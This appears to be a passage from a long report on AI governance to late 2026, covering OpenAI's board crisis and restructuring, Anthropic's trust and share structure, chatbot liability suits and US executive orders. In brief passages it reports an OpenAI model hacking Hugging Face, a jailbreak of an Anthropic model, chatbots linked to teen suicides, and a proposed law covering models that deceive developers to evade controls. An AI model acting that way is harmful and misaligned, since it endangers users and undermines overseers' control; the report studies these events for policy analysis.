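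Investors and executives spent the weekend pressing OpenAI's directors to reverse Altman's dismissal. On Sunday night the directors instead appointed Emmett Shear, a former head of the video site Twitch, as interim chief executive. Within hours Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research group at Microsoft. By the end of Monday, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow Altman and Brockman to Microsoft unless the board resigned. Sutskever also signed it and said he regretted his part in the dismissal.

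Late on Tuesday the two sides agreed that Altman would return. He accepted an investigation and did not immediately regain his board seat. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever gave up their seats. D'Angelo stayed, and two new directors joined him.

The directors had the formal power they needed, and nobody challenged the dismissal's validity in court. But they couldn't make employees stay, and OpenAI ran on Microsoft's computers. Many employees were also about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at roughly $86 billion. Toner reportedly told executives that letting OpenAI be destroyed could be consistent with its mission. That is a defensible reading of a charter that puts humanity ahead of investors, but destroying OpenAI would hardly have slowed AI down, because most of the same people would have continued their work at Microsoft.

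The rival explanation is that the board handled Altman's firing badly. The directors gave staff no example of what Altman had concealed, and they had no permanent successor ready. Mira Murati, their first choice as interim chief executive, soon supported his return. With evidence and a plan, the directors might have kept enough of the staff to survive.

A law firm hired by the new board found that the directors had acted within their authority, but that Altman's conduct had not required them to remove him. It blamed a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). Toner later said that Altman had misled the board about OpenAI's safety procedures, among other things. If so, the dispute was partly about safety, because the board couldn't properly supervise procedures it had been misled about.

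One case isn't enough to show which reading is right. Poor preparation partly explains why the board gave way in five days, but a better statement would not have changed the value of employees' shares or led Microsoft to withdraw its offer. The episode is probably stronger evidence about staff than about investors, because the offer would have had little effect if employees had been unwilling to accept it.

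### OpenAI's restructuring

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning its business into a public benefit corporation in which the nonprofit would own shares but give up control. Investors were pressing OpenAI to restructure. SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, later agreed to lead a $40 billion investment that could shrink by half if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of 2025.

However, the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, supervise charities and could have sued to stop the plan. After talks with them, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control. The two officials accepted a revised plan that October. Its main terms were:

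- The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the company, slightly less than Microsoft. It can get more shares if their price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.
- The foundation appoints every director of the commercial company and can remove them.
- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model, even one that meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds.
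- On questions of safety and security, directors must consider only the mission and not shareholders' returns.

The restructuring also removed the cap on investors' returns. Under the old terms, if every investor reached the cap, the nonprofit would receive all further gains. It would now receive about 26 cents of each further dollar, ignoring later share issues and any extra shares it might receive.

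Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement protects the mission better than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly handing out grants. But most of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, where she thought it was hard "not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, who had been one of Anthropic's first trustees, joined the foundation's board in September 2026 and attends the company's board meetings without a vote. Altman or someone he designates still ordinarily decides whether a model is safe enough to release, so the committee has to step in to stop a release.

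Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it tens of millions of dollars, sued in 2024, accusing its leaders of abandoning its charitable purpose. In March 2025 a federal judge refused to block the restructuring while the case went on. In May 2026 a jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge adopted that finding, so the verdict did not settle whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission.

Musk's own AI company, xAI, gave up a similar safeguard during the dispute. Musk had set up xAI in 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation, a legal form roughly equivalent to Anthropic's. By May 2024 the company had dropped that status without announcing it.

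OpenAI's settlement with the attorneys general may not be final. One critic told Fortune (2026) that if the structure lowered the price investors would pay in a stock listing, he would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask the attorneys general to modify the settlement.

### What Anthropic's trust has done

The trust has used its main power, which is to choose directors. Its appointees include Jay Kreps, who runs a software company; Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix; and Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis. In the forum post *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026) infers that the trust also chose Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan's appointment in April 2026 brought the trust's appointees to four of the seven board seats.

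That majority lasted only weeks. Kreps resigned in May, and his seat was still empty in late October. In the meantime the trust's appointees held three of the six occupied seats, and the chief executive could break ties under the charter then in force, according to loops. The trustees could have restored their majority by filling the seat, without having to win a vote or persuade an investor.

Existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with Anthropic. Of the first five, only the chairman, Neil "Buddy" Shah, remained by October. The other trustees by then were Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist. One seat was vacant. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the trust looked like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Its trustees need to recognise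 when a technical risk justifies overruling executives who know far more about it, which is a reason to want at least one alignment researcher among them.

The trustees' main influence is through the board, though they also help approve some Risk Reports. There is no public sign that they have removed a director or used their appointees to stop something management wanted.

### What investors bought in November 2026

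Anthropic's listing made its founders another centre of power. In September, The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that the company was asking shareholders to give its founders collective control of most votes. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares, a company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single share with 50.1% of the general vote and no claim on profits. Selling more stock to the public cannot dilute that voting power.

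In its filing, Anthropic warns buyers of ordinary shares that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of votes (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). If most of the founders cannot agree, their share of the vote is divided in the same proportions as the votes of ordinary shareholders. The founders lose that share after 90 days with fewer than three of them at the company. Directors will then serve staggered three-year terms, which makes a hostile takeover slower (KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*).

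The founders elect three directors and the trust elects four. With that majority, the trust's directors could dismiss Dario Amodei as chief executive, although the founders could keep him on the board. But the trust does not fully control one of its seats. According to 凤凰网, the board's nominating committee can reject the trust's choice for that seat, or its attempt to remove that seat's director without cause, and send the decision to an employee vote. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister, sits on that committee. In a serious conflict, the trust and the founders could each count on three seats, and employees might decide who held the seventh.

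During OpenAI's crisis, staff got Altman reinstated by threatening to leave. Anthropic's charter in effect gives its staff a formal version of that power, since their votes could affect control of the board, but this does not obviously favour caution. Mowshowitz read the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. Employees who care about safety might side with the trustees, but those with valuable shares would have a reason not to.

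Large investors have less formal power. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, put Amazon's stake at 14.6% and Google's at 13.4%, all in shares without a general vote. Microsoft had no vote at OpenAI in 2023 either. Anthropic's suppliers, including Google, do have contracts that govern when it can draw on their financing, but Zinner cautioned that these rights do not show that any supplier has used them to pressure the company.

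| Company | Who chooses the directors | Who can dismiss the chief executive | What investors can override |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2019–2023 | The nonprofit's existing directors | The nonprofit's board | Nothing, formally |
| OpenAI since October 2025 | The foundation | The company's board, which the foundation can replace | Not the foundation's choice of directors |
| Anthropic since November 2026 | The trust (four) and the founders' vote (three) | The board | Possibly the trust itself, by a supermajority |
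| Google DeepMind | Google | Google | Google owns it outright |

The word "possibly" is there because the 2023 escape clause was never fully public. Before the listing, loops found nothing in Anthropic's charter that would let shareholders override the trust without its consent, and inferred that the clause was in the unpublished trust agreement.

It is also unclear who would stop a dangerous release. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), in the business magazine Bilanz, describes the trust as able to block company decisions. But according to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026), the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy under the filing. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement to leave a decision about such a release to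 the board. He called the trust "a gamble of sorts on the character" of its members.

### Which safeguards worked

Only OpenAI's nonprofit board has used its power against a chief executive, and he returned within five days. The prediction that such a board could restrain a company's leader **failed** there. The sceptics' forecast that investors and staff would prevail **held** in 2023, but the restructuring partly contradicted it. Investors had the cap on their returns removed before it had limited anyone's profits, but the nonprofit kept control. Public officials with the power to sue defended the mission more successfully than the directors responsible for it.

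Several other safeguards changed before they were tested. Google refused to give DeepMind independence, and xAI dropped its status as a public benefit corporation after little more than a year. Anthropic gave its founders a majority of the general vote before its Long-Term Benefit Trust had ever opposed them. Anthropic's change protects the company from outside shareholders, which was one purpose of the trust, but it relies on the founders' judgement, which the trust was also supposed to check.

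The prediction that Anthropic's trust will put safety first in an emergency is **open**. So is the similar hope for OpenAI's safety committee, which has not publicly halted a release. The lack of a public halt is hard to interpret, because executives may behave more cautiously when they know someone could overrule them. The clearest test would be a profitable model that executives and staff want to release but the trustees or the committee want to stop.

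## Existing law, courts and regulators

The attorneys general of Delaware and California used existing charity law to change OpenAI's restructuring. Many optimists expected officials and courts to adapt to most AI harms in the same way, with little new legislation. They predicted that judges and agencies would apply product liability, negligence, consumer protection, copyright and industry-specific rules to AI, as they had to earlier technologies.

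### The case for existing law

In April 2023 four US agencies, including the CFPB, the federal regulator of consumer finance, issued a joint statement on automated systems. The CFPB's announcement included a quote from Lina Khan, then head of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC): "There is no AI exemption to the laws on the books." A year earlier the CFPB had told lenders that they had to explain why they had refused someone credit even if they used a complicated algorithm. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) describes how regulators had also applied existing rules to predictive software in hiring, housing and public benefits for years before ChatGPT.

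The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out a theory supporting the forecast in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, which would give institutions time to adjust. They would rather strengthen existing agencies than take drastic steps such as restricting who may build powerful models. Opponents of AI legislation can easily apply this argument too broadly. A review in Jotwell, where legal scholars recommend each other's work, pointed out that the argument does not extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes.

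Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, wants governments to punish harmful uses of AI under existing law and not regulate how models are built. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, opposes separate liability rules for AI. AEI's *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes* argues that defendants already cannot escape liability by saying "the AI did it", and that special rules would punish a company more for a machine's mistake than for the same mistake by an employee.

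### How a lawsuit is supposed to make AI safer

Liability makes a careless company pay for the harm it causes, so that taking care becomes cheaper than being sued. That requires five steps, and AI causes difficulties at each one:

1. Someone suffers a harm that a court will recognise. Death and financial loss qualify, but a slightly higher risk of catastrophe usually doesn't.
2. A claimant comes forward. Bereaved families do, but someone whom a chatbot has subtly misled may never find out.
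3. The claimant proves cause and fault. Chat logs help, but the user may have been ill before the conversations began, and developers often cannot explain why a model gave a particular answer.
4. The company pays damages. Most companies prefer to settle, and a secret settlement gives other developers little idea of what the law requires.
5. The company changes its product, and its rivals do the same because they expect similar suits.

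Proving fault also depends on whether the law treats a chatbot as a product. Strict product liability once let injured people win without showing that the manufacturer had been careless. According to Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work*, an influential 1998 guide for judges moved design cases towards weighing a product's risks against its usefulness, which is closer to negligence. In October 2026, OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss three suits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, arguing that ChatGPT isn't a product and that a chatbot isn't liable when someone uses factual information to commit a crime (Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*).

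Free speech is another defence. *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI* (Tone, 2026) describes a case in which two people needed liver transplants after eating mushrooms in 1988 that a published guide had identified as safe. A federal appeals court refused to hold the publisher liable. If courts treat a chatbot's answers like the pages of a book, many suits against AI companies will fail. But a chatbot, unlike a book, can respond to someone who has just told it that he wants to die, which seems a good reason for courts to treat the two differently. If judges accept OpenAI's defences, they will undercut the industry's assurance that existing law is enough.

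### Twenty-two months from a death to a settlement

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, formed an intense attachment to a chatbot made by Character.AI. His mother's lawsuit was among the first to test liability for a chatbot.

| Date | Event | Months since the death |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Setzer dies by suicide | 0 |
| October 2024 | His mother, Megan Garcia, sues Character.AI, its founders and Google | 8 |
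| May 2025 | A federal judge lets most of the case proceed, including product liability claims | 15 |
| November 2025 | Character.AI bars users under 18 from open-ended chats | 21 |
| January 2026 | The parties agree to settle | 22 |

In the May 2025 ruling, the judge said she was not prepared, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. Other courts don't have to follow her ruling. The court dismissed the case after the parties settled, giving them 90 days to finalise the agreement, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused the death (JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026)). ABC 17 News reported that the defendants also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, and did not immediately disclose the terms.

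Character.AI changed its product before it settled, so the prospect of losing in court may have been enough to prompt the change. The lawsuit probably helped, but nobody can say by how much, because the company was also under other pressure by then. In August 2025, 44 attorneys general had warned a dozen AI companies about harm to children (Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Demands Companies End Predatory AI Interactions with Kids* (2025)). The FTC had demanded information about companion chatbots from seven companies, and California had passed a law on these chatbots.

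OpenAI reacted faster. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI in August, and the company introduced parental controls in September. It later began estimating users' ages from how they use the chatbot, and in August 2026 it launched a version for teenagers. That October the watchdog group Common Sense Media said some of its protections didn't work as intended, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026).

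### Why the authors did better

Authors who sued Anthropic in August 2024 won much more money. The company had downloaded millions of books from pirate websites, starting in 2021. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training a model on lawfully bought books was fair use, which needs no permission, but keeping a library of pirated copies was not. In September Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 works, and to destroy the pirated files.

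American copyright law made the third and fourth steps much easier for the authors than for Garcia. They did not have to show that piracy had cost them sales, because the law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each work that someone wilfully copies. For 480,000 works the maximum would be $72 billion, an amount few companies would risk at trial. American law sets no comparable damages for cases in which a chatbot encourages a delusion.

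The settlement changed AI training less than its size suggests. Anthropic had begun buying and scanning printed books before the authors sued, and other developers could conclude from Alsup's ruling that they were allowed to train on books if they bought copies.

### State attorneys general

On 1 June 2026 Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Its claims include negligence, defective design, failure to warn, public nuisance and deceptive trade practices. It also sued Sam Altman personally, who had signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. In the Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), the state argues that OpenAI's leaders released ChatGPT even though they believed AI could cause "the extinction of humanity", and that this danger outweighs any benefit to consumers.

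Consumer protection law avoids some of the difficulties that families face when they sue, because a state can seek penalties for a misleading safety claim without proving that a chatbot caused a particular death. Florida's law allows penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, so the maximum would be $10 billion if a court counted one violation for each of a million users.

The parties spent the first three months disputing which court should hear the case. OpenAI moved it to federal court, and in July Florida asked for it to be sent back. By 10 September a federal judge had returned it to state court, finding that she had no jurisdiction (Mealey's' *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026)). On 28 September Florida asked the state court for a temporary injunction to keep minors off ChatGPT and stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent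 guardrails. The state's lawyers wrote that OpenAI's leaders had themselves "asked the government to tie them to the mast" (Stan's *Stop calling it safe* (2026)). There was no public sign of a ruling by early December.

Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October, mainly alleging that it called its products safe when they were not (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). The states cite suicides, violence, delusions, bad medical advice and the Hugging Face incident. Iowa is also suing separately over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. Some of the states want courts to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned (Xinhua, *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it had built strong protections for young users and wanted to work with states on industry-wide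 rules.

State attorneys general responded quickly after an OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face in July 2026. On 3 August, 15 of them demanded an explanation from the company (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). They warned it to preserve its records and said it might have broken consumer protection and privacy laws (Fox Business, *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*). Three weeks later, Alabama Attorney General Steve Marshall announced a subpoena over the hack (Alabama Attorney General, 2026).

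The coalition suing OpenAI is still fairly narrow. Eight attorneys general sued in October, seven of them Republicans, whereas 42 took part in the 2023 litigation against Meta over harm to children (Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026)). Meta settled for $18 billion in August 2026. If the suits against OpenAI take as long, they will end in about 2029.

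| Case | Harm | Suit | First main result | Time from harm to result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors against Anthropic | From 2021 | August 2024 | $1.5 billion settlement, September 2025 | About 4 years |
| Garcia against Character.AI | February 2024 | October 2024 | Ban on open-ended chats for minors, November 2025 | 21 months |
| Raine against OpenAI | April 2025 | August 2025 | Parental controls, September 2025 | 5 months |
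| Eight states against OpenAI (Hugging Face claims) | July 2026 | October 2026 | None by early December 2026 | – |

Investigations can affect a company before any judgment. OpenAI filed confidentially for a share listing in June 2026, and American securities rules require companies going public to tell investors about important investigations. OpenAI would have to disclose a subpoena from 42 states, according to The Innovation Attorney's *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation*.

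### Federal agencies pull back

Federal agencies have enforced existing law less consistently since Khan's promise. In September 2024 the FTC announced five cases against companies that it accused of using AI to deceive people. One was against DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer" and paid $193,000, and another was against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. The order against Rytr became final that December, but a year later the FTC, under new leadership, set it aside as an unjustified burden on AI innovation.

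The FTC continued to scrutinize AI under its new leadership, which opened the inquiry into companion chatbots. But the decision to release Rytr shows a weakness in the optimists' forecast. Officials can change how they enforce a statute even when its text stays the same, so an administration that wants faster AI development can weaken existing law without Congress.

### Harms too large to pay for

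Liability deters a company only if it can pay and if someone is left to collect. Let *p* be the probability that a model causes a disaster, *H* the harm in dollars, *A* the company's assets and *q* the chance that the victims win in court. Then

expected harm = *p* × *H*

expected payment = *p* × *q* × min(*H*, *A*)

Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $20 trillion of harm, its developer has $1 trillion, and the victims would certainly win in court. The expected harm is $200 billion, but the developer's expected payment is only $10 billion. The developer would therefore refuse to spend $11 billion on a safeguard that removed the risk, although the safeguard would be worth about 18 times its cost. In ordinary cases *H* is far smaller than *A*, so better evidence and clearer law can fix most of the problem by raising *q*, but *q* is zero if everyone is dead.

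The usual reply is that developers should have to insure themselves against catastrophe. Insurers would then inspect their safeguards and charge careless developers more, so a company would pay for a risk before anything went wrong. But no general American law requires such insurance, so people who make this reply can't also claim that existing law is enough. Insurers also have limited assets. The United States has required nuclear plant operators to carry insurance since 1957, and it caps their liability because private insurers would not cover the worst accidents. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that several large insurers had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI from ordinary business policies.

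In 2024, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed that when an AI system causes a modest harm that could easily have been a catastrophe (a near miss), courts should add punitive damages for the larger risk the developer took. In the example above, liability leaves $190 billion of expected harm unpaid. If the same model also had a 50% chance of causing a near miss, a court would have to award $380 billion after one to make up the difference. The developer could pay that, but if the near miss did $100 million of damage, the award would be 3,800 times the harm. The Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, so Weil's idea would need legislation or a large change in how judges think about punishment.

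Unlike damages, an injunction can stop a company before anyone is hurt. Florida is asking for one. A judge who granted it would have to decide which guardrails are good enough for a frontier model, with little technical staff and no settled standard to apply. A state court in Highlands County, Florida, may also have limited power to control training in other states.

### Everyday and catastrophic harms

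The claim that existing law would suffice for everyday harms has partly held up. Families and authors won settlements, and companies added age checks and parental controls, largely without new AI statutes. But remedies often took years, and courts have not decided whether a chatbot is a product or whether its answers are protected speech. If OpenAI wins on either question, many pending suits could fail, and legislatures would have to pass new laws to cover those harms.

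The claim is **open** for catastrophic harms, though the evidence leans against it. Damages cannot deter a disaster that would bankrupt the developer many times over, and no court had ordered a company to stop training a frontier model by early December 2026. This would not trouble Narayanan and Kapoor, who doubt that such disasters are likely enough to plan policy around. For anyone who thinks they are likely, the suits over the Hugging Face incident are more encouraging than the theory of liability. Attorneys general responded to a misbehaving model within weeks, contrary to a strict forecast of neglect, but they had to use laws written mainly to stop businesses from cheating their customers.

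## United States federal policy

The state attorneys general who sued OpenAI relied on consumer protection law partly because Congress had never written rules for frontier models. Presidents have made most federal AI policy by executive order, which a new president can revoke on the first day in office. Federal policy has changed direction twice since 2023, and each change seemed to match the predictions of a different group of forecasters.

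### Biden's reporting rule

President Biden's executive order on AI of 30 October 2023 covered topics from hiring discrimination to visas for AI experts, but little of it bound private companies. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, lists only two main kinds of regulation in the order, one for AI developers and one for cloud companies.

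Section 4.2 of *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) set reporting rules for developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Developers had to tell the government about their current and planned training runs, their security, who held the model's weights, and the results of their safety tests. They also had to report any cluster of chips capable of 10^20 operations a second. Running at its theoretical maximum, such a cluster would reach the 10^26 threshold in 10^6 seconds, or about twelve days. No model known at the time had used that much computation, so the rule was aimed at the next generation of models.

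Biden based the rule on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, objected that he was using a Cold War law for an order driven by broader worries about discrimination and jobs. The rule was weaker than its critics suggested, because it required companies to disclose test results but gave officials no new power to act on them. A company could report that its model was dangerous and then release it.

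Optimists such as Barnett took President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, issued eleven months after ChatGPT's release, as proof that the government was paying attention. By then, a forecast that governments would completely neglect AI risk was already wrong about the White House.

Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, predicted in July 2023 that a package of AI laws would come within "months", according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Threat Unites Bipartisan Senate Group Helmed by Schumer*. Congress had not passed such a package by December 2026. In the summer of 2023, Schumer's group held three closed briefings to teach senators about AI. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), who complained to Schumer about the secrecy at the time, call it a consequential mistake in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*.

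### Repeal

President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. The Commerce Department had proposed a permanent regulation requiring quarterly reports in September 2024 but had not finalized it, so the reporting requirement ended with the order. On 23 January, Trump signed another order that made American dominance in AI the aim of federal policy.

Pessimists could reasonably feel vindicated. The only federal rule written for frontier models lasted less than fifteen months and ended while the models were improving quickly, the opposite of what Barnett had predicted.

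Still, the repeal is poor evidence for predictions of neglect, because the new administration talked about AI often. It thought the main danger was losing to China, and that safety rules would make this more likely. To someone worried about catastrophe, the administration was focused on the wrong problem, which better fits predictions of an inadequate response.

### Attempts to block state laws

With no federal rule, the states became the main source of binding requirements, and the administration's allies tried to stop them. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Preemption usually replaces many state rules with one federal rule, but this bill did not include one.

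The Senate's version instead used federal broadband money to pressure states. On 1 July 2025 senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. Few of them were thinking mainly about extinction. Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican who proposed the removal, wanted to protect children online and musicians whose voices AI can copy. Still, the vote shows that an industry with the president's support could not get Congress to forbid state regulation.

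Trump then tried to limit state AI laws without Congress. In an order signed on 11 December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), he argued that a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination" might force models to give false answers. He also accused some states of regulating beyond their borders. The order told the attorney general to create a litigation task force solely to challenge state AI laws, which she did in January 2026.

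A president can't cancel a state law, so the task force has to persuade judges. Its argument about state borders is difficult because in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld California's rules on pork sold in the state, although nearly all of the pork came from farms elsewhere. Despite the threat of lawsuits, Illinois legislators passed a frontier safety bill within about six months of the order, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

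### The reversal of 2026

Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to hold back Mythos because of its hacking abilities alarmed officials, according to NPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). The Trump administration had promised to leave AI companies alone, but it began drafting an order on frontier models.

Trump was due to sign the executive order in front of technology executives on 21 May, but cancelled because he disliked the text. He told reporters that he would not risk slowing the United States down while it was ahead of China, PBS reported. He signed a revised version on 2 June. In BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), Sean Cooksey, a lobbyist who had been Vice President Vance's counsel, called the revision a minor win for the industry. It cut the government's preview of new models from 90 days to 30,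 but he saw little other change. He noted that companies still feared a voluntary system would later become compulsory.

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, also known as Executive Order 14409, sets out the system in three steps:

1. The National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using classified tests of hacking ability, which models count as "covered frontier models".
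2. The developer of such a model may give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it.
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure, for example, can repair their systems before attackers get similar tools.

Under another clause, these provisions cannot be read as authorizing mandatory licensing. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that the order provided no new money, did not define "covered frontier model" and would have gaps if a major developer declined to take part.

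| | Biden's order, 2023 | Trump's order, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10^26 FLOP | Strong at hacking in classified tests |
| Developer's part | Must report training runs, security and test results | May offer up to 30 days' early access |
| Main concern | Several, including weapons, hacking and loss of control | Hacking |
| New power to stop a release | None | None |

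The second threshold is better in one respect, because it measures something dangerous that a model can do. Training computation is only a proxy for that, though outsiders can at least know how much was used.

On 12 June, ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department nevertheless directed Anthropic to suspend access to its two best models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including its own employees. US export law can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreign national as an export even when that person is in the United States. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by switching both models off for everyone.

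According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, which essentially consisted of asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. In the demonstration that Anthropic reviewed, this turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known and that rival models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic argued that if the government recalled every model with this kind of weakness, no company could release any model. Anthropic had an obvious interest in making that argument, but the government published no evidence against which to check the company's account.

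Anthropic announced on 30 June that the government had relaxed the controls, and the company restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result "a fragile truce".

At the government's request, OpenAI changed its plans and on 26 June released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Altman called this "bad news" on Twitter. OpenAI also said it didn't want such a process to become the long-term default, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

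In early August officials reportedly finished the voluntary framework that the June order called for. They refused to publish it, and several senators wrote to ask what it contained.

### Is it a licensing system?

The Center for American Progress argues that these steps together amount to licensing, although none would alone. Officials set the standard for a model, help choose its first users and in effect decide when the public may use it. Some people on the right had reached the same conclusion earlier. *What Should Be Done* (2026), published by the Foundation for American Innovation on 26 June, recalls its writer's prediction at the signing that the order would amount to involuntary licensing, and says events have proved it right.

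There are reasons not to call this system licensing. No statute punishes a company for withholding its model from the government, and the June directive was a recall after release, whereas a licence is granted before release. GPT-5.6 is a better example of licensing, because OpenAI was ready to launch but waited, at the government's request, until officials agreed. OpenAI had just seen Anthropic lose two products overnight, so its consent is weak evidence that the system is voluntary.

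The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, warned that if the White House vets models before release, it can demand concessions from companies whose revenue depends on its approval. Those demands might start with safety and later extend to what a model is allowed to say. RANE, a risk consultancy, thought the restrictions could slow American companies and help Chinese rivals sell competing models.

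Critics on the left mostly accept that a government may need to block a dangerous model, but object to how this administration did it. The Center for American Progress concedes that another administration might have taken similar action against Mythos. It worries that secret, unreviewable decisions invite favouritism. For example, officials could name one political party a "trusted partner" before an election and leave out the other. The think tank wants Congress to grant a temporary power to restrict models, with public disclosure and a right to go to court. Anthropic similarly supports a power to block unsafe releases under a transparent process set by statute.

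Hostility to Anthropic may have been part of the reason for the June directive. The administration had been fighting the company for months over limits on military use of Claude, and Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* presented the view that officials were using regulation to hurt a company they disliked. If that were the only reason, the withdrawal would not be evidence of how governments adapt to AI. But the request to OpenAI two weeks later is hard to explain as part of a feud with Anthropic, and suggests that officials were also worried about the models.

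Courts have been less of an obstacle than some lawyers expected. In early June, Just Security, an online law journal, published a forecast that judges would immediately block any permit scheme without a plausible basis in statute. The administration avoided that test by using existing export-control powers against Anthropic, which complied at once, and by making only a request to OpenAI.

### Bills without a vote

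Members of Congress have proposed many AI bills. On 4 June, two days after Trump signed his order, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. The 269-page draft would have overridden state laws for three years. A safety group said it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

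Seven weeks later the two turned the part on frontier models into a bill, the FRONTIER Act, with three sponsors from each party. Representative Obernolte's office announced it in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The largest developers would have to publish safety frameworks, submit to independent audits and report serious incidents to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The sponsors also narrowed the preemption of state law. According to a statement on Capitol Releases, this helped win over Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft.

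According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Representative Trahan's office, the Under Secretary would license the auditors and have 180 days to write rules on what a framework must contain and how to oversee the auditors. Reportable incidents would include theft of a model's weights, loss of control, and cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls and so materially raises the risk of catastrophe.

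The last item is relevant to Barnett's forecast about American rules for uncovering deception. The definition alone would not make his forecast come true, because reporting a deception after someone notices it is easier than testing for unnoticed ones. Still, the subject had moved from alignment forums into a bipartisan bill within three years.

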